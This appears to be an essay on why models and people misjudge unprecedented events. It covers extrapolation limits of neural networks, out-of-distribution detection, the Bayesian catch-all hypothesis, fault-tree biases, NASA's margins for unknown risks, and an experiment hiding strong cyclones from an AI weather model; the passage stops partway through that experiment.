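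A network may extrapolate even a linear function wrongly if its training data are not varied enough. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealised network learns a linear function correctly everywhere, given enough examples, if those examples cover every direction from the origin. When they held one input constant in the training data, or restricted some inputs to values of one sign, the errors were much larger. They give the example of a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts. A model trained on it may fail on a camel elsewhere, because the collection lacks some combinations of animal and background.

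Using different units builds a different assumption into the network. Two-layer networks with units that square their inputs extrapolated a quadratic function well, but four-layer networks with the same units did not, because squaring a square produces higher powers. A ReLU network can also approximate a quadratic well inside the range of the data, so a good fit there is little evidence of which network will extrapolate correctly. Xu and colleagues conclude that extrapolating well on non-linear tasks depends on building the right kind of non-linearity into the network or its inputs, which requires knowledge of the subject or a long search. Their theorems do not cover the much larger and differently built networks behind current language models.

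### Most new inputs are outside the hull

If each training case is a single number between 1 and 10, a new case of 20 is clearly outside the data. When each case is described by many numbers, the usual equivalent of a range is the *convex hull*, the set of all weighted averages of the training points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins marking the points. Predicting for a point inside the hull is called *interpolation*, and predicting for a point outside it is called *extrapolation*.

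In high dimensions, almost every new point lies outside the convex hull of the earlier ones. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, the chance that a new point lies inside the hull of *N* earlier ones tends to zero if *N* is below 2<sup>*d*/2</sup>/*d*, and to one if *N* is above that threshold. With 100 dimensions, the threshold is about 11 trillion points. A standard ImageNet photograph has 150,528 dimensions, one for each colour value of each pixel.

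A new point lies outside the convex hull of the data if it is more extreme than all the data in even one direction, and with enough dimensions nearly every new point is. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) makes the same observation in terms of volume, most of which lies near the boundary in high dimensions. In a 100-dimensional ball, 99.4% of the volume is in the outermost 5% of the radius.

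Balestriero and colleagues also checked real images, because these are far from evenly spread. They kept a random selection of the 512 numbers that a trained image network computes for each ImageNet photograph. With 10 of those numbers, about 90% of the test photographs lay inside the hull of a million training photographs. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

These test photographs came from the same source as the training photographs, and image networks classify such photographs very well. Being outside the hull therefore does not imply failure, and Balestriero and colleagues conclude that it is a poor guide to how well a model will generalise. Being inside does not guarantee success either, since the two rules in the toy example differ at *x* = 8. A forecaster learns more by asking whether the assumption used to extend a model beyond its data still holds for the new case.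 An image network's assumptions are likely to hold for another photograph of a dog, even one outside the hull in a hundred directions, whereas a river model's are more likely to fail when water goes over the levee.

### What training does with rare cases

An extreme event may also have little influence on a model even when the training data include it. Training usually adjusts a model to make its average error on those data as low as possible. Suppose a dataset has a million cases, and a model's error is 0.1 on every ordinary case and 100 on a single rare one. The rare case adds 100/1,000,000, or 0.0001, to the average. Eliminating that error would improve the average by about as much as lowering the error on every ordinary case from 0.1 to 0.0999. If the model can make only one of these improvements, the average gives no reason to choose the first, even if the rare case is a disaster.

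A large network may be able to fit both common and rare cases, and developers can count each rare case a thousand times in training. Neither helps with an event that has never occurred in the data, because there is no example to fit or count.

A second effect comes from how training measures error. Many models that predict quantities learn by minimising the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Suppose that on mornings with a certain weather pattern, 10 mm of rain follows nine times in ten and 110 mm follows one time in ten. The expected squared error of a forecast *f* is:

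0.9(*f* − 10)² + 0.1(*f* − 110)²

The expected squared error is lowest at *f* = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 110 = 20, so the best forecast by this measure is 20 mm, an amount that never falls. In general, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the *conditional mean*, the average of all possible outcomes weighted by their probability given the model's inputs. This average is correct, but someone deciding whether to evacuate a campsite needs to know that there is a 10% chance of 110 mm.

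Uncertainty about location has a similar effect. If a model forecasts 100 mm of rain for one town and it falls on the next town instead, the forecast is wrong by 100 mm in both places, for a total squared error of 20,000. A forecast of no rain in either town would have had a total squared error of 10,000.

In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) looked for this smoothing in ten AI weather models. The seven trained to minimise squared error lost fine detail as their forecasts reached further ahead, and by day five they had less than half the real atmosphere's variation at scales of about 500 km. The other three, trained on different objectives, kept their detail, although one of them, Atlas, added too much. The split is not perfectly clean, because the paper also reports excess fine detail in Pangu-Weather, one of the seven. But the seven have very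 different designs, so the training objective is the most likely cause. Garg and colleagues also cite an experiment in which changing only GraphCast's training objective sharpened its effective resolution from 1,250 km to 160 km.

They go further and argue that all such models underestimate record-breaking extremes, by an amount that grows in proportion to how far the event exceeds the record. They describe this as proved in the abstract, but the paper has only a sketch of a proof under unstated "regularity conditions". The key step is that the model's response at the edge of the data is flatter than the true one. That is plausible, but it does not follow from squared error alone. If the inputs fully determine the outcome, the conditional mean equals the outcome, so predicting the mean does not mute extremes. The error can also go in either direction, because a straight line eventually runs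 below a quadratic curve but above a square-root curve. Researchers have tested for muted extremes more directly by withholding the strongest storms from a weather model's training and by comparing forecasts of record heat with what happened.

### Whether a system can notice unfamiliar inputs

A model that can't predict an unfamiliar case might still be useful if it could flag the case for a person to handle, but ordinary classifiers don't do this by default. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* gives the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs, which returns an answer even for a picture of a pizza. The network's two probabilities have to add up to 1, so it can't express "neither".

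An old proposal is to train a second model to estimate how probable each input is under the training distribution, and to reject inputs with low values. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail completely. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where a lower figure means a likelier image. The model therefore assigned much higher likelihoods to the house numbers, even though it had been trained only on CIFAR-10. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap amounts to a factor of about 2<sup>3,300</sup> in probability density.

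Two other types of model made the same mistake. When Glow was trained on house numbers instead, it did not rate the CIFAR-10 photographs as likelier. Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect partly to the lower variance of the house-number images. Density differs from probability, and a small region can have a very high density while containing almost none of the cases. If 3,072 independent values each follow a standard bell curve, the density is highest where all of them are zero, but practically every sample lies about 55 units from that point. An image close to it would get a very high score despite being nothing like the data.

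Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that choosing a better model would not remove the difficulty. By Bayes's rule, the probability that an input *x* is foreign depends on the ratio *p*(*x* | foreign)/*p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is its density under the training distribution. Training data provide information about *p*(*x*) but not about *p*(*x* | foreign). Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign values one centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar data would flag −3 as strange, even though −3 is far more likely to be familiar than foreign.

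To detect foreign inputs, someone has to assume what they look like. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that rejecting low-density inputs is the best possible method if foreign inputs are spread evenly over all possibilities. Images of house numbers, for example, do not meet that condition, because they are not spread evenly over all possible images.

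Other detectors measure either how uncertain a classifier's prediction is or how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training data. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A feature-based detector ranked a random dog as stranger than a random familiar image only 53.7% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Training had never required the network to learn what separates cats from dogs. In their broader test of 14 image models, uncertainty-based detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

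Larger networks make it easier to tell familiar examples from foreign ones, but the improvement is slow. Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier on both kinds of example to see how well the networks' features could distinguish them at best. Even with the largest network they tried, the classifier ranked more than 5% of familiar–foreign pairs in the wrong order on a hard test.

Adding a "something else" class has the same problem. In one experiment, Li and colleagues taught a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". The network correctly put bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

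### Theorems about detection, and newer detectors

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when such detection can be learned. Their learner trains only on familiar classes, then must assign each new input either to one of those classes or to a single class for everything foreign. They call detection learnable if some algorithm's performance gets arbitrarily close to that of the best available rule as the sample grows, at a single rate that holds for every combination of familiar and foreign distributions under consideration.

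If every combination is allowed, detection of foreign inputs is provably not learnable with any set of rules that offers a real choice. The same input can be foreign in one world and familiar in another, yet the training data can't show the difference because they contain no foreign inputs and are identical in both.

Even when familiar and foreign inputs never overlap, standard fully connected networks can learn to detect the foreign ones if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a small colour image with 3,072 values of 256 levels each has 256<sup>3,072</sup> possible versions, so the guarantee is of little practical use.

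Fang and colleagues also show that detection is learnable in some cases. When there are finitely many familiar distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a single rule can come close to the best possible performance on the familiar inputs and on every kind of foreign input that might turn up. Checking this condition requires knowing which foreign inputs might turn up. They advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere.

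Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that the theory is too pessimistic, since detectors work reasonably well in practice. Several of the negative results become positive under a weaker, "non-uniform" definition of learnability. Roughly, this definition lets the amount of data needed vary from problem to problem, while the stricter one requires a single amount that is always enough. The weaker definition still provides a guarantee, but a user who doesn't know which problem they face may not know whether they have enough data.

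Work from 2026 has improved detection but still requires an assumption. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, corrects models like Glow by distorting each input before scoring it, and distorts it more the less it resembles a stored bank of familiar examples. This restores the expected order of familiar and foreign images on standard tests, even when the model receives only meaningless noise in place of the image. That suggests much of the improvement comes from the comparison with the stored examples, which requires someone to choose how to measure resemblance.

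*AP-OOD* (2026) presents a method for detecting text unlike a model's training data, such as a cooking recipe given to a model that summarises news, and reports better detection in summarisation and translation. The method can also use examples of such text if the developer has some. For general-purpose language models, it is less clear what counts as unlike the training data because, as *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes, that data covers so much of the web. These models can still be confidently wrong on rare cases, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026).

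The thesis with the toy dataset extends the comparison of the two rules to large networks. Some changes to a network's parameters leave its predictions on the training data essentially unchanged but alter them elsewhere. The method generates many networks that differ only in those ways and compares their answers on a new input. A large disagreement is a good reason to distrust the answers, as with the two rules, which agree at *x* = 3 but are 581 apart at *x* = 20. The thesis reports the best results to date for large models on detecting foreign inputs. However, the networks all share one design, so if that design builds in a wrong assumption, they can all agree and be wrong.

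### New theorems and unseen events

AI systems now regularly produce things that were in nobody's data, so they can do more than rearrange what they were trained on. This looks like an objection to the claim that data alone do not settle what lies outside them. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, wrote that this one "invents a completely new bizarre code", as Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the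 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

These proofs are compatible with the limits on inference from data, because the axioms of mathematics already determine whether a theorem follows from them. A proof can also be very strange, since a checker can test each step. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper almost unreadable, but it came with a Lean certificate. A system with a reliable checker can make many failed attempts and keep the one that works.

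Estimating how often an unseen event will occur can take a very long record. Suppose one forecaster gives a new kind of disaster a 1% chance each year and another gives it 0.01%. No axioms determine which is right, and a year without the disaster is little help, because the first forecaster gave that outcome a 99% chance and the second 99.99%. By the 3/*n* rule, ruling out the 1% figure at the usual 95% level would take about 300 years without the disaster, and the risk would have to stay the same throughout.

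The new abilities help with the part of forecasting that resembles proof. A system might use the laws of mechanics to identify a previously undescribed failure, such as a certain wind bringing down a bridge of a new design, and engineers could check the calculation before anyone built the bridge. Estimating the yearly chance of such a wind would still require weather records and an assumption about the frequency of winds stronger than any on record.

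## Leaving room for possibilities nobody has described

An engineer considering how a new bridge might fail could list high wind, metal fatigue and a ship hitting a pier, and give each a probability. In Bayesian reasoning, the probabilities of competing hypotheses must add up to 1. If the engineer divides all of that among the listed causes, nothing remains for a cause that nobody has thought of. G.A. Barnard made this objection to Leonard Savage, a leading advocate of Bayesian statistics, in a discussion published in 1962, arguing that nobody can ever list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data.

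The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed in 1970 to complete the list with the catch-all hypothesis, but the catch-all is hard to use. To update a hypothesis, a Bayesian needs its *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The likelihood of the catch-all *C* is an average over every hypothesis *h* it contains:

P(*E* | *C*) = Σ P(*h* | *C*) P(*E* | *h*)

Nobody can calculate this sum, because nobody knows which hypotheses it includes. Shimony advised giving the catch-all no numerical probability, as Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015) report in *New theory about old evidence*.

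### A hypothesis that arrives late

Wenmackers and Romeijn describe a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella with a strip. A dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five strips come out positive. The probability of that is 0.01<sup>5</sup>, or one in ten billion, for a careful kitchen and 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or 0.032%, for a careless one. An inspector who started at 50–50 would now be 99.99997% sure the kitchen is careless.

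The inspector then realizes that the strips themselves may be contaminated, which would make every test positive. Suppose the inspector decides that this hypothesis should have had a prior probability of 1%, and splits the other 99% equally between the two original hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of five positives | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful kitchen | 49.5% | 0.00000001% | 0.0000005% |
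| Careless kitchen | 49.5% | 0.032% | 1.6% |
| Contaminated strips | 1% | 100% | 98.4% |

The near-certainty about the kitchen is gone, although the inspector has done no new tests. But a careless kitchen is still about 3.2 million times as likely as a careful one, because adding a third hypothesis did not change how well the other two fit the evidence.

If the inspector had instead reserved 1% for a catch-all at the start, the five positives would have settled very little, because their probability under the catch-all could be anything from 0 to 1. The catch-all's posterior could therefore be anything from 0 to 98.4%, and the posterior for a careless kitchen anything from 1.6% to almost 100%. Evidence like this would let the inspector rank the listed hypotheses, but not tell whether any of them is true.

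Ignoring a missing hypothesis can cause a large error even when the hypothesis is improbable. *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) discusses the idea that a good approximation of the prior probability of a theory's denial also gives a good approximation of the denial's likelihood. The inspector's case is a counterexample. Leaving out contamination lowers the prior probability that the kitchen is *not* shown to be careful only from 50.5% to 49.5%, but it lowers the likelihood of the five positives under that denial from 2% to 0.032%, a factor of about 63.

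The inspector chose the 1% prior after seeing the results, which is risky because anyone can invent a hypothesis that fits old evidence perfectly. The exact figure matters little in this case, since contamination is the most likely explanation at any prior above about 1 in 6,250. Testing a strip on something known to be clean would be a better check than arguing about the prior.

In general, it is unclear where the probability of a late hypothesis should come from. The philosopher John Earman considered "shaving" it off the catch-all, but objected that later theories would then get less and less probability. If the catch-all starts at 20% and each new theory takes half of what remains, the fifth gets 0.6%, whatever its merits. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by leaving the catch-all's probability indefinite. The drawback is that the probabilities of the named hypotheses then hold only relative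 to the list.

De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* defends the catch-all against the common complaint that there is no principled way to give it a probability. Her example is someone holding a wrapped book who thinks it must be a novel or poetry and has never heard of short stories. De Canson argues that "something else" was part of the space of possibilities all along, and that learning about short stories only divides that space more finely. This preserves the standard mathematics, but a forecaster still has to put a number on "something else". Good–Turing supplies one when there is a sample of similar cases to count, but there is usually no such sample for a list of rival explanations.

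### How beliefs should change when the list grows

Philosophers call it *awareness growth* when someone considers a possibility they had not considered before. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson use the term both for discovering something new, as scientists did with the greenhouse effect, and for remembering something familiar that had slipped one's mind. In their example, a tenant deciding whether to buy a flat considers only whether the rent will go up. The tenant might then realise that the landlord could sell, which adds a possibility, or that interest rates could change, which divides the existing possibilities into more specific ones.

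The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for both situations, based on assumptions about how people choose between options. If *A* and *B* cannot both be true, and P and P<sup>+</sup> are a person's probabilities before and after awareness grows, then:

P(*A*)/P(*B*) = P<sup>+</sup>(*A*)/P<sup>+</sup>(*B*)

A tenant who thinks noisy neighbours are twice as likely as quiet ones should still think so after realising that the landlord might sell. The food inspector likewise keeps the same odds between the two kinds of kitchen.

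Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule fails whenever the new possibility affects the relative likelihood of the old ones. Suppose you see your partner, who claimed to be working late, enter your best friend's house. You conclude that the two are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they may instead be planning your surprise birthday party. An affair should now seem less likely compared with an innocent friendship, so the ratio of their probabilities should change.

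In an example from the philosopher Anna Mahtani, you are about to see the toss of a fair ten-pence coin and believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads and a lion 50% each. You then learn that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. If you think one coin in ten does, the sensible probabilities are 50% for heads, 45% for a lion and 5% for Stonehenge. Keeping heads and a lion equally likely while leaving 5% for Stonehenge would put each at 47.5%, which contradicts the assumption that the coin is fair.

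A defender of Karni and Vierø could answer that in such cases the person first adds the new possibility, keeping the old ratios intact, and then learns something from it that changes those ratios. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as artificial, because nothing prompts the second step. The dispute matters little to a forecaster, since both sides end up with the same probabilities. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) relaxed the original theory so that a discovery can also rule out some of the old possibilities.

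Steele and Stefánsson offer a condition under which the old ratio stays the same, rather than a general rule. Roughly, the new possibility must not favour either side of the comparison, and the two old probabilities must be unchanged when the new possibility is set aside. They acknowledge that the conclusion then follows by logic alone. The condition is useful as a check. Before applying old odds to a longer list of possibilities, a forecaster should ask whether the new possibility is evidence about those odds.

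They also propose a principle for people who expect their list to grow. Someone planning a day at the beach might give sun 40%, cloud 40%, and 20% to some kind of weather they haven't thought of, which happens to be mist. If they expect to raise the 20% to 30% once they know what the missing weather is, they should raise it now. More generally, if the person might end up with any of several sets of probabilities P<sub>1</sub><sup>+</sup>, P<sub>2</sub><sup>+</sup> and so on, the present probability of *A* should be their average, weighted by how likely each set is:

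P(*A*) = Σ P(P<sub>*i*</sub><sup>+</sup>) P<sub>*i*</sub><sup>+</sup>(*A*)

Someone who breaks this rule can be led to accept a series of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. The rule applies only if the person expects to change solely by becoming more aware. It makes the 20% consistent with the person's expectations but doesn't supply those expectations.

Steele and Stefánsson suggest drawing on experience with comparable decisions. Their example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which nobody has tried at anywhere near the necessary scale. A policymaker might prefer the plan under every foreseen outcome and still reject it, because unforeseen effects of major technologies have often been bad. This is ordinary expected-utility reasoning with a catch-all for unforeseen outcomes. Its conclusion depends heavily on which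 past technologies the policymaker regards as comparable.

### What scientists failed to imagine

The history of science offers some evidence about how often well-informed people miss an important possibility. The philosopher Kyle Stanford used this history to build an argument in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), which Chakravartty (2007) summarizes in *What you don't know can't hurt you*. Scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted the evidence of their day at least as well as the theories they believed, and that later scientists adopted. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, had not considered special relativity. Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably missing such theories too.

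Stanford attributes the pattern to the limits of human thought. *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* quotes him as writing that our faculties are "not well-suited to exhausting" the space of serious alternatives. The paper disputes his claim that this is the most important challenge to *scientific realism*, the view that our best theories are approximately true even about things nobody can observe.

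Chakravartty accepts that scientists overlook alternatives but calls the argument a red herring, because parts of a theory can survive its replacement. Physicists from Thomson to Bohr had very different theories of the electron, but all believed in negative charge and could reliably manipulate charged things in experiments. Chakravartty thinks such detailed causal knowledge is a good guide to what later theories will keep. Stanford worries that people can identify the surviving parts only in hindsight. Magnus (2009) holds that overlooked alternatives help explain where science falls short but give reason to doubt only some theories.

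Chakravartty's reply is convincing about electrons, but it is less reassuring about harms, because people can have reliable knowledge of how something works without knowing all its consequences. Early industrialists' knowledge of burning coal was sound enough to build factories around, but they failed to consider that burning it on a large scale would change the climate.

The history also can't show whether the catch-all should get a probability of 5% or 40%, because it consists largely of theories that scientists later replaced, and no one has a matching count of theories that had no serious alternative. It is still a good reason to give the catch-all more than a token probability in a young field.

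### How much people leave for "all other problems"

Psychologists have measured how people account for possibilities missing from a list. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published the best-known experiment in 1978 as *Fault trees*. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Theirs showed why a car might not start and had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch.

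People who saw the full tree gave "all other problems" 7.8% on average. Another group saw a tree without the starting, ignition and vandalism branches, to which the first group had given 39% in total. If the second group had moved all of that to "all other problems", the figure would have been 46.8%, but it was only 14%. When the researchers instead removed the battery, fuel and engine branches, the figure should have been 61.1% but was 22.7%. Experienced mechanics did better, but their figure still rose only about half as much as it should have.

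The researchers also found that splitting a branch in two made people consider it more important. Otherwise, adding detail to the tree had little effect.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, again found that people moved too little probability to "all other" when branches were missing. They tested whether this happens because the missing causes don't come to mind, because people are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or because people trust the tree they are given. If trust is the reason, the result would look less like a failure of imagination, since it is reasonable to assume that an expert's diagram of car faults includes the battery. The same trust is dangerous when a list of AI harms comes from people who had no record to work from.

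Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler generalised the finding in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description *A* has some support, s(*A*), and the judged probability of *A* rather than *B* is s(*A*)/(s(*A*) + s(*B*)). Breaking a description into parts, which they called *unpacking*, tends to increase its total support. In one of their studies, students estimated that 58% of deaths were from natural causes. Others gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%.

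More than 90% of deaths in the United States are natural, so unpacking brought the students' estimates closer to the truth. But unpacking can also inflate an estimate that is already too high, and *Typical versus Atypical Unpacking* (Sloman and colleagues, 2004) found that naming unusual examples could lower the estimate. People judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" less likely than death from disease. A forecaster who illustrates "something else" with far-fetched disasters may therefore make it seem less likely.

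In all these experiments, people worked from descriptions. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues compared this with learning by trial. They asked 100 students to choose between gambles. Half read the odds, while the others pressed buttons to draw sample outcomes for as long as they liked before choosing. One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the students who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who sampled.

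Small samples explain much of this. The students typically drew about 15 times across both options. Someone who draws seven times from the risky option has a 48% chance (0.9<sup>7</sup>) of never seeing the large loss. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) analysed more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found that the gap between description and experience was robust. Reliance on small samples was its largest cause, but some of the gap remained even when sampling error was almost absent.

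The students who sampled knew that outcomes might be missing from their sample and could have kept drawing for free. A company that has run a system for a year without a disaster is in a similar position, except that gathering more experience takes time and may cause harm. People gave too little weight to what they had not seen in both the car experiment, where the gaps were in a list, and the gambling experiment, where the gaps were in their own experience.

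### NASA's allowance for unknown risks

Engineers usually estimate the risk of a complex system with a *probabilistic risk assessment*, which describes the ways the system could fail and adds up their probabilities. The total leaves out any failure that nobody has described, and engineers have tried to correct for this by adding a safety margin. In the NASA-funded paper *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett used past programmes to estimate how large the margin should be.

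Their main example is the Space Shuttle, for which estimates of the chance of losing the crew on one flight varied widely. A 1982 study based on engineering judgement put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and a 1983 study that relied more on data put it at about 1 in 35. NASA's assessments gave 1 in 131 in 1995 and 1 in 234 in 1998. After the loss of Columbia in 2003, fuller assessments gave between 1 in 61 and 1 in 90.

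NASA later used its most complete model to estimate the risk at each launch. According to collectSPACE, the risk was 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, the last of which was Challenger's fatal flight in 1986. At the time, managers believed the risk was 1 in 100,000, and engineers believed it was about 1 in 100. Benjamin and colleagues give a slightly lower retrospective estimate for the first flight, about 1 in 12.

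The flight record rules out the managers' figure for practical purposes, since at that rate the chance of any loss in 25 flights would have been about 1 in 4,000. But it fits the engineers' figure and the retrospective model's about equally well, since the chance of 24 safe flights followed by a loss is about 0.8% on the engineers' figure and 0.7% on the model's. The case for 1 in 10 depends on what investigators later learned about the shuttle's weaknesses, and therefore on the model being right.

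Benjamin and colleagues then removed from the model what the Challenger and Columbia accidents had revealed. They concluded that the real risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have predicted before the 25th flight, and about three times what one would have predicted before the 87th. Risk sometimes rose despite growing experience. The estimate increased by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank and more debris hit the shuttle.

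Engineers already knew that the rubber seals that failed on Challenger could fail in the cold, and that foam like the piece that struck Columbia could damage the shuttle, but they underestimated both dangers. The two accidents are therefore good evidence that people give known risks too little weight, but weak evidence about risks nobody has described.

Nuclear power provides a closer test. A major American study in 1975 predicted one core meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012 there had been three accidents with meltdowns in 15,080 reactor-years worldwide, about four times the predicted rate. If the prediction had been right, the chance of three or more would have been about 4%. Benjamin and colleagues argue that, of the three, only Fukushima came from a known risk. The study had not considered the inadequate control-room instruments that contributed to the accident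 at Three Mile Island, and risk analyses at the time left out the kind of actions that operators took at Chernobyl. The comparison is imperfect because the prediction was for American reactors and two of the three accidents happened elsewhere.

New rockets show a similar pattern. Benjamin and colleagues found that 28% of the launches among a system's first five failed, compared with 7% of all launches in the systems they examined. From such cases they derived a *margin ratio*, which is the risk to add for unknown and underestimated dangers divided by the known risk.

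| Margin ratio | Kind of system | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights or equivalent, with risk no longer falling | Several mature launchers |
| About 1 | New, with familiar technology, little time pressure and safety first | Early Delta rockets |
| About 2 | New, with moderate time pressure and cost as important as safety; or new technology under heavy time pressure, but safety first | Early Atlas rockets; the Shuttle with later improvements |
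| About 4 | New technology, heavy time pressure and cost or schedule at least as important as safety | Early Shuttle flights |
| Up to 9 | New technology, extreme time pressure and safety well below cost or schedule | Early Soyuz and Molniya rockets |

If the ratio of unknown to known risk is 4, the total risk is five times the known risk. To keep the total risk at or below an acceptable maximum of 1 in 100 per flight, the known risk must be no more than 1 in 500.

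The method assumes that the new system resembles the old ones. Most of the data come from spaceflight, and the researchers matched ratios to conditions such as time pressure after they knew how each programme had turned out. A technology unlike any in the data has no obvious row in the table, so a panel of experts would have to choose one. The ratios also apply only if the assessment of known risks is thorough, because multiplying a careless estimate by five can still give far too low a figure.

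Multiplication also assumes that unknown risks rise and fall with known ones. Benjamin and colleagues defend this by pointing out that safety measures often protect against more than one danger. After the Columbia accident, NASA began photographing the shuttle in orbit to look for foam damage, and the photographs could also reveal damage from meteoroids. But Benjamin and colleagues accept that a narrow fix has no such benefit. If engineers halve the known risk by replacing one faulty valve, the formula also halves the allowance for unknown risks, although those risks have not changed. If an assessment finds no way for a system to cause a certain harm, the known risk of that harm is zero, so the allowance is zero too, whatever the ratio.

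## An experiment that hid the strongest storms from a weather model

Engineers have only one history of each technology, so they can't see how their risk estimates would have differed if a particular disaster were missing from the record. Weather researchers can run a similar test by deleting storms from an AI model's training data and training it again. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) deleted the strongest tropical cyclones, also known as hurricanes or typhoons, and tested whether the model could forecast storms stronger than any left in its training data.

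Sun and colleagues call such storms *gray swans*. Lin and Emanuel (2015), in *Grey swan tropical cyclones*, had used the term for destructive storms that people could not predict from history alone but might predict by combining historical data with physical knowledge. One of their examples is a cyclone in the Persian Gulf, where nobody has recorded one. A "black swan", by contrast, takes everyone by surprise. Sun and colleagues use "gray swan" more narrowly, for weather that is physically possible but rarer and stronger than anything in a model's training data, so the same storm can be a gray swan for one model and not for another.

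### The five training sets

The experiment used FourCastNet, a neural network from the chip company Nvidia. It takes a snapshot of the global atmosphere, described by 20 variables such as wind and pressure across a grid, and predicts the same variables six hours later. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input extends the forecast to several days. The network contains no equations of physics and learns only from past snapshots.

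Sun and colleagues trained the weather model on data from 1979 to 2015 and tested it on storms from 2018 to 2023. The data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They measured a storm's strength by the sea-level air pressure at its centre. Normal pressure is about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa), and tropical cyclones with lower central pressure generally have stronger winds. ERA5 underestimates the strength of these storms, so the researchers adjusted their thresholds to compensate. In ERA5, a central pressure below 988 hPa roughly corresponds to Category 3 or higher on the five-point hurricane scale. They counted a storm as Category 5 if its central pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours.

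| Training set | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| Weak storms only | Snapshots with pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, about 25% of the data |
| Random cut | The same number of snapshots, chosen at random from those without a strong tropical storm |
| No strong Pacific storms | Snapshots with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical western Pacific |
| No strong Atlantic storms | Snapshots with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

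They trained five models on each set, starting each model from different random values, for a total of 25. Each model took about a week to train on four high-end processors, so the whole experiment took about 700 processor-days.

The random cut controls for the size of the dataset. Deleting the strong storms also deleted a quarter of the data, and a model might forecast badly just because it had less to learn from. The random cut was equally large and had the same seasonal pattern, but it kept every strong tropical storm. If models trained on it still forecast strong storms well, a smaller dataset can't explain why the weak-storm models fail. The control set does have a slightly higher share of snapshots with strong storms than the full set, about a third instead of a quarter.

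### What the models forecast

The test set contained 20 Category 5 storms. According to the *Supporting Information* by Sun and colleagues (2025), 13 were in the western Pacific, four in the North Atlantic and three in the Indian Ocean. One of the 20 never happened, because an error in the physics-based model behind ERA5 created it. It is still a usable test case because the researchers used ERA5 both to train the models and to score them. For each training set, they ran each of the five models from 51 slightly different starting conditions per storm, which gave 255 forecasts of each storm.

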